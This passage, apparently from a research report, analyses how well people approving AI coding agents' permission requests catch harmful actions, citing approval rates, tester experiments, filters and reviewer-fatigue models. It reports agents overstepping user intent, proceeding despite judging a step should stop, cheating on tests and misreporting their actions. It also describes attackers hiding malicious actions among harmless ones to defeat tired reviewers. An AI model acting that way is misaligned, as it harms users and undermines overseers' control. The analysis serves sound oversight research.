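The 97% approval rate alone can't show that many users click without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 5 of them harmful. A perfect approver would refuse only those 5 and approve 99.5%, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. The table shows three other approvers.

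| Approver | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, and also refuses some harmless requests | 5 of 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 0 or 1 of 5 | 29 or 30 | 97% |
| Never refuses | 0 of 5 | 0 | 100% |

The rate also doesn't measure how common harmful requests are, because users refuse some harmless actions when they change their minds or prefer another method, and they approve some harmful ones by mistake.

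Anthropic's better evidence compares users' responses to plans and to individual commands. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are willing to refuse when they have read something they disagree with. But a plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it to change one of them. The average plan probably contains more to object to than the average command, so even attentive users would reject plans more often.

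People's settings are clearer evidence that many don't want to review commands at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Harmful actions that run this way are not misses in the sense of signal detection theory, because the user never saw a request. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved actions that the user had allowed to run automatically.

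### What approvers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could report more than one habit. A third said they had become less careful over time, mainly as requests became familiar.

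About 77% of them said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This extra care should help when a request is clearly a deletion. It would help less with a harmful script that has a harmless name, or with an action that fits the task but goes further than the user intended.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. They found that 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 67% among the rest, a difference that chance could explain. The share who often approved a given type without close review ranged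 from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many requests they approve. Approving without reading may also lead to more incidents for people to know about. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than others for six of the seven types of action.

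People who look at the changed lines of code seem to be an exception. They were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands.

All these figures are self-reported, and people who click without thinking are unlikely to know how often they do it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows why. It reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI: four undergraduates, four graduate students and four working professionals. Some said they approved commands without examining them. One explained that someone who only wants the end result pays no attention to the commands that lead to it.

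Several deliberately put less effort into checking when the stakes were low, when time was short or after the agent had done well for a while. One participant knew this was a bad habit and described it as a matter of discipline rather than awareness. Choosing to check less is close to the reasoning behind the best criterion, since checking takes effort and there is little reason to spend it on an agent that is rarely wrong. But another participant said that when busy they might not notice they had stopped checking, and a third realised it only after finding that the AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

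### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic also tested how people respond to dangerous requests. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

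The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The totals Anthropic gives are enough to work out how the testers' decisions overlapped with auto mode's.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands auto mode blocked but 5% of those it allowed. Adding their refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only the few requests the classifier rated as uncertain might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

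Rarity alone is unlikely to explain so many misses. In Wolfe and colleagues' tool search, people missed 30% of targets at 1% prevalence, but these testers missed 86%. The commands were also meant to be obvious, and an attentive person seldom misses a very strong target, even when reluctant to report one. Most likely, many testers did not read the request. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have cared little about damage to an environment that wasn't theirs.

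Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The drop may be a vigilance decrement, but it could also occur because testers who have seen 50 harmless requests in a row have learned that danger is rare. And unless the experimenters randomized when the dangerous command appeared, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Whatever caused the drop, testers already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session.

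Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity or criterion. The company also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify a change to its own product. Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier article, where it reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions and conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

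### A simulated day with an assistant

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Yan calls these 7 actions overreach, and they made up 39% of the proposed actions for every participant.

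One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. They refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones, and spent about eight seconds on each request. If we treat these averages as one person's rates, they give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 and a criterion (c) of about 0.7. If both errors were equally bad, the best criterion at 39% prevalence would be about 0.25, so these people leaned towards approving even though overreach was common.

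Some of the approvals may not have been errors. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the phone call, the group refused 68% of the overreaching actions.

For a second group, of 44 people, an AI reviewer allowed eight necessary actions automatically and sent the other ten to the participant. Seven of those ten were overreach, a prevalence of 70%. Participants refused 53.9% of the overreach actions, slightly less than the first group, although the gap is small enough to be chance. They should have refused more if higher prevalence makes people more willing to refuse. They may not have noticed that most of their requests were doubtful, since each person saw only ten, or they may have assumed that the reviewer had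 filtered out anything bad. The comparison can't separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of having a reviewer.

The remaining 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who judged every action. Yan recruited some of the group later and without random assignment, but the result does not support the idea that people would judge each request more carefully if they received fewer.

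### Checking an agent's finished work

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 36 people who could program in Python. Participants gave six small tasks to a coding agent and handed in the result when they were satisfied. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the check missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

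People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required check, for example by running the code or asking the agent to look it over. When they missed a defect, it was usually because they had tested the wrong thing. In 34 of the 43 misses, nothing they did produced evidence of the defect. In another five, the evidence was on the screen but they didn't recognise what it meant, and in four they noticed the defect but failed to fix it. Peltier and Becker's eye tracking showed a similar split in visual search for rare targets, where people had never looked at the target in about three-quarters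 of the misses.

A visible failure seemed to make people briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. In Wolfe and Van Wert's model of search, correct "absent" answers have an effect similar to that of the correct code. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Over the whole experiment, people fixed silent defects about equally often before and after a visible failure.

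Judging finished code differs from approving a command, because the programmer can run the code and spend several minutes checking it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people checked the steps of a computer-use agent that answered questions, a task closer to ordinary office use. People missed small but important errors when they used the usual step-by-step display. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate.

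None of these experiments deliberately varied how common the harmful or faulty cases were. Two-thirds of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* had a defect, 39% of the actions in Yan's scripted day were overreach, and each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command. We can therefore only infer from other kinds of work whether approvers show the low-prevalence effect and how large it is. To measure it, an experiment would have to show different groups the same harmful requests at different rates and count the harmless requests each group refused.

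### How often agents propose something harmful

Developers and testers have published several figures that look like the prevalence an approver faces but measure something else.

The closest estimate of how often agents' actions are harmful comes from Anthropic's test of its classifier on 10,000 real actions by Claude Code, taken from its own employees' work. The classifier blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic counts these as false alarms, which assumes that the actions were harmless. If instead every blocked action was harmful, and the classifier missed 17% of harmful actions, as it did with the 52 collected from real sessions, then about 48 of the 10,000 were harmful, or one in 200. That is a rough upper limit for this sample, provided Anthropic had not removed harmful actions beforehand. The share could be higher among the requests that people see, because agents read files without asking,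 so those harmless actions never reach an approver.

Figures for whole sessions are larger but harder to interpret. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. False alarms could account for all of these blocks. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, a session in which it checks 26 actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

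Anthropic also had another AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Neither percentage is a rate for ordinary use, because only flagged sessions were graded. Users also chose their own mode, and people who approve manually may do riskier work.

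Other tests measure how often an agent takes a harmful step that someone has set up for it. *SEAM* (2026) reports that five configurations of computer-use agents confirmed the harmful step in 18% to 79% of harmful tasks. The experimenters also showed the model the same screen and asked whether to stop or proceed. On tasks where it answered "stop", the agent still went ahead 16% to 68% of the time. An approver could not rely on these agents to ask for help every time they were able to recognise the harm.

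The success rate of attacks by outsiders is another conditional rate. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. The attacks succeeded in 0.09% of attempts against the latest Claude models without the classifier, and in 19% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer. Multiplying such a rate by the share of an agent's actions that encounter malicious instructions would give the prevalence of successful attacks, but the tests don't measure that share in ordinary work.

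OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, its safety report on the model, says that GPT-5.6 tends to go beyond what the user intended more than GPT-5.5 does, though absolute rates "remain low". For the successor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and counted about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating on a test differs from harming a user, but in both cases the agent does something its instructions don't permit. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication.

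Some harmful requests are also harder to spot than others. Anthropic lists four causes of harmful actions: an agent that takes too much initiative, an honest mistake about what an action will affect, hidden instructions from an attacker, and an agent with goals of its own, though it says it doesn't currently see the last in practice. Its internal log includes an agent that deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Actions like these can look much like the harmless requests around them because they come from a sensible attempt to finish the job.

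## What the evidence predicts when one proposal in a thousand is harmful

Any prediction about approvers has to combine assumptions with results from other tasks. If an approver answers 200 proposals a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful proposal would arrive about once every five working days, or 50 times in a year of 250 working days. A prevalence of one in 1,000 is a fifth of the rough upper limit implied by Anthropic's test on its employees' work.

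### A day with 200 proposals

Assume that the approver has a sensitivity (d′) of 2, reads every proposal and keeps the same criterion (c) all day. Assume also that each proposal is either harmful or harmless, that harmful ones arrive at random, and that refusing one prevents its harm.

With a criterion of 0, the approver catches 84% of harmful proposals and refuses 32 harmless ones a day. With a criterion of 1, the approver catches 50% and refuses about 4.5 harmless ones a day. Over a year, the approver misses 8 harmful proposals and refuses about 7,900 harmless ones with the lower criterion, and misses 25 and refuses about 1,100 with the higher one.

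The rule for the best criterion gives 0 if a miss is 999 times as bad as a needless refusal, and 1 if a miss is about 135 times as bad. An approver who thought the two errors equally bad would set the criterion at about 3.5 and catch fewer than 1% of harmful proposals.

Experiments suggest that a real person's criterion could plausibly fall between 0 and 1, although the prevalences tested were 40 to 800 times the one in the example. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, people's criterion averaged 0.53 after blocks with a target in 20% of cases and 0.20 after blocks with a target in 80%. The drivers tested by Kosovicheva and colleagues averaged 0.99 when 4% of clips contained a hazard and they got feedback on every clip, but 0.46 without that feedback.

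A sensitivity of 2 may be too high. *The Geometry of Suspicion*, an eye-tracking study of how people judge e-mails, reports an average sensitivity of 1.62 for telling genuine messages from phishing messages, which are meant to trick the reader into giving away information or opening something harmful. At 1.6, the approver would catch 79% of harmful proposals and refuse 42 harmless ones a day with a criterion of 0, or catch 42% and refuse 7 with a criterion of 1.

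### Approving half of them unread

If the approver allows half of the proposals without reading them, both catch rates halve, to 42% and 25%. Needless refusals halve too, so the agent's work goes more smoothly and the approver has little reason to notice a problem.

Reading only half of the proposals also limits how much any other improvement can help. If training raised the approver's sensitivity from 2 to 3, with the criterion still at 0, the share of harmful proposals caught would rise from 84% to 93% for someone who read everything, but only from 42% to 47% for someone who read half.

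This assumes that the approver skips harmful and harmless proposals equally often. If harmful ones tended to look routine and the approver skipped 70% of them, the catch rates would be 25% and 15%. If they tended to look alarming, the loss would be smaller.

### Adding a filter

A filter could examine every proposal first, allow most of them automatically and send the rest to the approver. Suppose it sends the approver 90% of harmful proposals and 5% of harmless ones. The approver then gets about 10 requests a day, and 1.8% of them are harmful instead of 0.1%.

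| Arrangement | Harmful caught, c = 0 | Harmless refused a day, c = 0 | Harmful caught, c = 1 | Harmless refused a day, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver reads all 200 | 84% | 32 | 50% | 4.5 |
| Approver reads half of the 200 | 42% | 16 | 25% | 2.3 |
| Filter, approver reads all 10 | 76% | 1.6 | 45% | 0.2 |
| Filter, approver reads half of the 10 | 38% | 0.8 | 23% | 0.1 |

The combined catch rate is the filter's 90% multiplied by the approver's rate. The filter allows a tenth of the harmful proposals before anyone sees them, so it slightly lowers the catch rate for an approver who was already reading everything. The catch rate rises if having fewer requests makes the approver read more carefully or skip fewer of them. Someone who skipped half of 200 requests but reads all 10 that remain after filtering goes from catching 42% of harmful proposals to catching 76%.

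The higher prevalence could also make the approver more willing to refuse. A fall in the criterion from 1 to 0.86 would make up for the filter's misses, and a fall to 0.5 would bring the combined catch rate to 62%. Whether the criterion would fall depends on how one extrapolates. Caruso and colleagues estimated the shift per percentage point of prevalence, and at their rate a rise of 1.7 points would hardly change the criterion. In the Airport Scanner data, detection followed the logarithm of a target's frequency, so making harmful proposals 18 times as common should raise detection a great deal. The approver would still meet a harmful request only about once every five or six working days, and might not notice the change.

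The table also assumes that sensitivity stays at 2 after filtering, which is probably optimistic. The harmless proposals that reach the approver are the ones the filter flagged as suspicious, so they are harder to tell from harmful ones. If sensitivity fell to 1, the combined catch rates would be 62% and 28%.

The filter could instead block everything it flags. That would stop 90% of harmful proposals, more than any arrangement in the table, but it would also block 10 harmless ones a day. An approver who reviews the flagged proposals lets through about 290 harmless actions for every harmful one with a criterion of 0, and about 110 with a criterion of 1. Adding a person to this filter is therefore worthwhile only if a harmful action is less than a few hundred times as bad as a blocked harmless one.

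### A reviewer who tires

So far the approver's attention has not depended on the number of requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose attention does. A program gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a capacity, C, and then becomes less reliable with each further review:

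reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C), but never below 0.2

Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Actions in the last two groups count as dangerous if they run without a proper review.

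| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that got through at that setting | Dangerous actions that got through if the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending every action to the reviewer let more danger through than sending about two-thirds of them. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. No human reviewer took part, and Turan chose the capacity, the rate of decline and the minimum instead of estimating them from people. About two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, so the percentages do not apply when only one action in 1,000 is.

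If the approver in the worked example is Turan's reviewer, who has a capacity of 25 reviews and starts fresh each day, they catch 38% of harmful proposals when there are 200 proposals a day. With the filter, the reviewer never reaches capacity, and the combined catch rate is 90%. The filter more than doubles the catch rate for this reviewer, but slightly lowered it for an approver whose attention never changed.

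The model's reviewer performs too well at the start. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of clearly dangerous commands even early in a session. The modeled decline in performance may also be too steep for professional inspectors, since English breast-screening readers went through 200 women's mammograms without a measurable drop in cancer detection. Turan suggests measuring the curve in a study with real reviewers.

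An attacker could exploit a reviewer who tires. In Turan's simulation, the attacker hid one malicious action behind a run of harmless ones. When the program sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sent only 26%, the attack began to succeed only after about 100 harmless actions.

Turan also questions whether every action is either harmful or harmless, as the worked example assumes. A language model labelled the same 125 actions in three roles, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Agreement between the roles was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. These results don't show how far people would agree. But if people differ that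 much, the prevalence of harmful proposals depends on whose judgement counts, and an approver's "false alarm" may be an action that someone else in the organisation wanted stopped.

### Rare attacks in e-mail and network traffic

The closest experiments on prevalence with written material come from computer security. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), people did simulated clerical work with 300 e-mails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and as they became rarer, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of their prevalence.

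The sample was only 33 students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post by a security company. Each student in the 1% group saw three attacks. If the groups were equal in size, the result for that group is based on about 33 attacks in total.

Sawyer and Hancock used the term "prevalence paradox" for their finding that as automatic defences remove more attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain. The defences are still useful. If a filter removed 95% of attacks and the rest became twice as likely to succeed, successful attacks would still fall by 90%.

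The filter in the worked example mainly removes harmless proposals, so harmful ones become more common among those the approver sees. Better training of the agent, or a program that blocks dangerous actions outright, would instead make harmful proposals rarer, just as an e-mail filter makes harmful messages rarer in the inbox. The approver's catch rate might then fall even as the total harm fell.

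Later phishing studies have had mixed results. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, ran three experiments and found that making phishing rarer could lower people's sensitivity, whereas in most search experiments rarity mainly changes the criterion. When half of the e-mails were phishing, having more e-mails to judge reduced accuracy. In all three experiments, people detected phishing at close to chance but were overconfident and reported little difficulty. Because they were already close to guessing, there was little room to measure how much worse people get when targets are rare.

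In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the effect with real e-mails and more of them. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Misses, sensitivity and the criterion did not differ significantly between the groups. This counts against a large effect, but people in the 1% group would have seen few phishing messages, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

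Field evidence is hard to interpret. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review, cites a finding that users in countries where spam is more common are 59% less likely to click on it, but such countries differ in many other ways. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 50,000 Walmart employees who received simulated phishing e-mails clicked in 7.22% of cases and reported the message in 16.81%. Most of them apparently did neither, and ignoring a phishing e-mail is safe. An approver can't ignore a request in the same way, because both the agent and the approver's own work are held up until the approver answers.

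*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) tested prevalence and pace together in a network-monitoring experiment. Twenty-four people watched lines of internet addresses for 40 minutes and pressed a key when a new line matched one already on the screen. Six people did each version, and nobody received feedback after training.

| New lines appeared | Detected, target in 5% of updates | Detected, target in 20% of updates |
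|---|---|---|
| Every 7.5 seconds | 89% | 89% |
| Every 3.75 seconds | 56% | 77% |

Rarity seemed to matter only at the faster pace, though with six people in each group that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Detection averaged about 80% in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last. A press counted only if it came within three seconds, far less time than an approver normally has.

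### What approvers share with screeners and watch-keepers

Rarity is the clearest similarity between the approver's task and the experiments. Harmful proposals in the worked example are ten times rarer than the tools in the 2005 search experiment, and an approver can learn from weeks of harmless requests that the next one is probably harmless too. The evidence supports the prediction that approvers will become more inclined to allow requests, but almost none of it comes from prevalences as low as one in 1,000.

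An approver also gets into the habit of giving one answer, as people did in the Sustained Attention to Response Task. The habitual key press was wrong for 11% of the digits in that task, while "allow" is wrong for 0.1% of the proposals in the worked example, so the approver's habit may be stronger. However, the approver is under less time pressure.

Harmful actions come in many kinds, and reviewers may be more likely to miss the rare kinds than the common ones, as people are in visual search. Kosovicheva and colleagues describe a driving-simulator experiment in which people reported every bus and motorcycle and were slower to detect whichever was rarer. This happened even though the vehicles were easy to recognise and people knew exactly what to look for.

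Long sessions are a weaker similarity between the experiments and approving an agent's actions. Two hundred proposals over eight hours average one every 2.4 minutes, about 19 times slower than the slower pace in *Cyber Vigilance*. But requests do not arrive evenly, and the programmer who complained of having to click every ten seconds was working at close to that slower pace. People in the experiment detected 89% of targets at that pace, whether the targets were rare or not.

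### What is different about approving an agent's actions

Approvers read text instead of searching an image, so the evidence on quitting a search too early applies only to some requests. A one-line command leaves little to search, and the hard part is recognising what it does. A change to several hundred lines of code is more like a baggage image, because the approver can stop before reaching the dangerous part. Where people look matters even in an e-mail. In *The Geometry of Suspicion*, people who detected phishing had spread their gaze more widely and evenly over the message, while those who missed it or raised false alarms tended to look at a few places.

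An approver also knows what the agent is supposed to be doing, whereas a screener doesn't know why a passenger packed a particular object. A programmer who asked for a spelling correction has good reason to question a request to delete a database. This knowledge should raise sensitivity, but the advantage shrinks as agents take over more of the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers became distant from the code they had to review, and experienced developers relied too much on an agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language. Their paper argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment.

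People who lack the knowledge to judge a request may respond to rarity in the opposite way. In *Hip fracture or not*, experts reported fractures more readily when fractures were common, as in most research on the low-prevalence effect, but novices reported them more readily when they were rare. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.04). An approver who doesn't understand shell commands might likewise refuse more of them when harm is rare, although there is no sign of this in the high approval rates seen in real use.

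Approvers also get little feedback, which should weaken the effect of rarity. The feedback they do get mostly discourages refusal, because a needless refusal immediately stops the work.

Unlike the displays in the tool search, an agent's proposal usually comes with an explanation, which can give the approver a reason to believe the action is safe. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions, and that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they have done. An approver who accepts the explanation may never examine the command itself.

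Harmful proposals may also be disguised. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* cites a phishing experiment in which adding personal details from social networks raised the response rate from 16% to 72%. An attacker who has planted instructions for an agent has the same reason to make the resulting request look like part of the task. In the worked example, disguise lowers sensitivity for the proposals an attacker wants approved. Harm can also be spread over several actions that may each look harmless. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file.

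Finally, harmful proposals may arrive together, because one misunderstanding or one malicious web page can affect a whole series of actions. If an approver with a criterion of 1 judged five related harmful proposals independently, the chance of refusing at least one would be 97%. If a single belief decided all five judgments, the chance would stay at 50%. A refusal may also come too late if an earlier action has already deleted the files.

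### Whether the comparison exaggerates the danger

Results from baggage and letter searches arguably make approval look worse than it is. An approver knows the task, can take as long as necessary and can ask the agent for an explanation. Approval mostly lacks the conditions that produce the largest effects, which are fast decisions and feedback after every case. Rarity made no clear difference to drivers who got no feedback on each clip, to Wei's e-mail readers or to people working at the slower pace in *Cyber Vigilance*. Many agent mistakes are also reversible, and a sandbox or backup can limit the damage from a miss.

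These points weaken the prediction that rarity by itself will make an attentive approver much worse. They are less reassuring about approvers as a group, because extra time and knowledge help only those who use them. Job experience did not prevent the low-prevalence effect either. Weatherford and colleagues found it among people who check identity documents for a living, and newly trained baggage officers showed it too. Security is usually a secondary task for approvers, as it is for the office workers in *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*. That review cites a study in which employees who felt overloaded were more likely to click on a simulated phishing link.

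Approvers may also miss more harmful requests because they don't read them than because harmful requests are rare. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. An approver with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0 would refuse that few if they read 16% of requests, and one with a criterion of 1 would do so if they read 27%. If every tester who read the command had refused it, the share would be 14%. Paid testers in a test environment may read less than people protecting their own files, but in the worked example a careful approver who read only half of the requests would catch fewer harmful ones than if they read every request and raised their criterion from 0 to 1.
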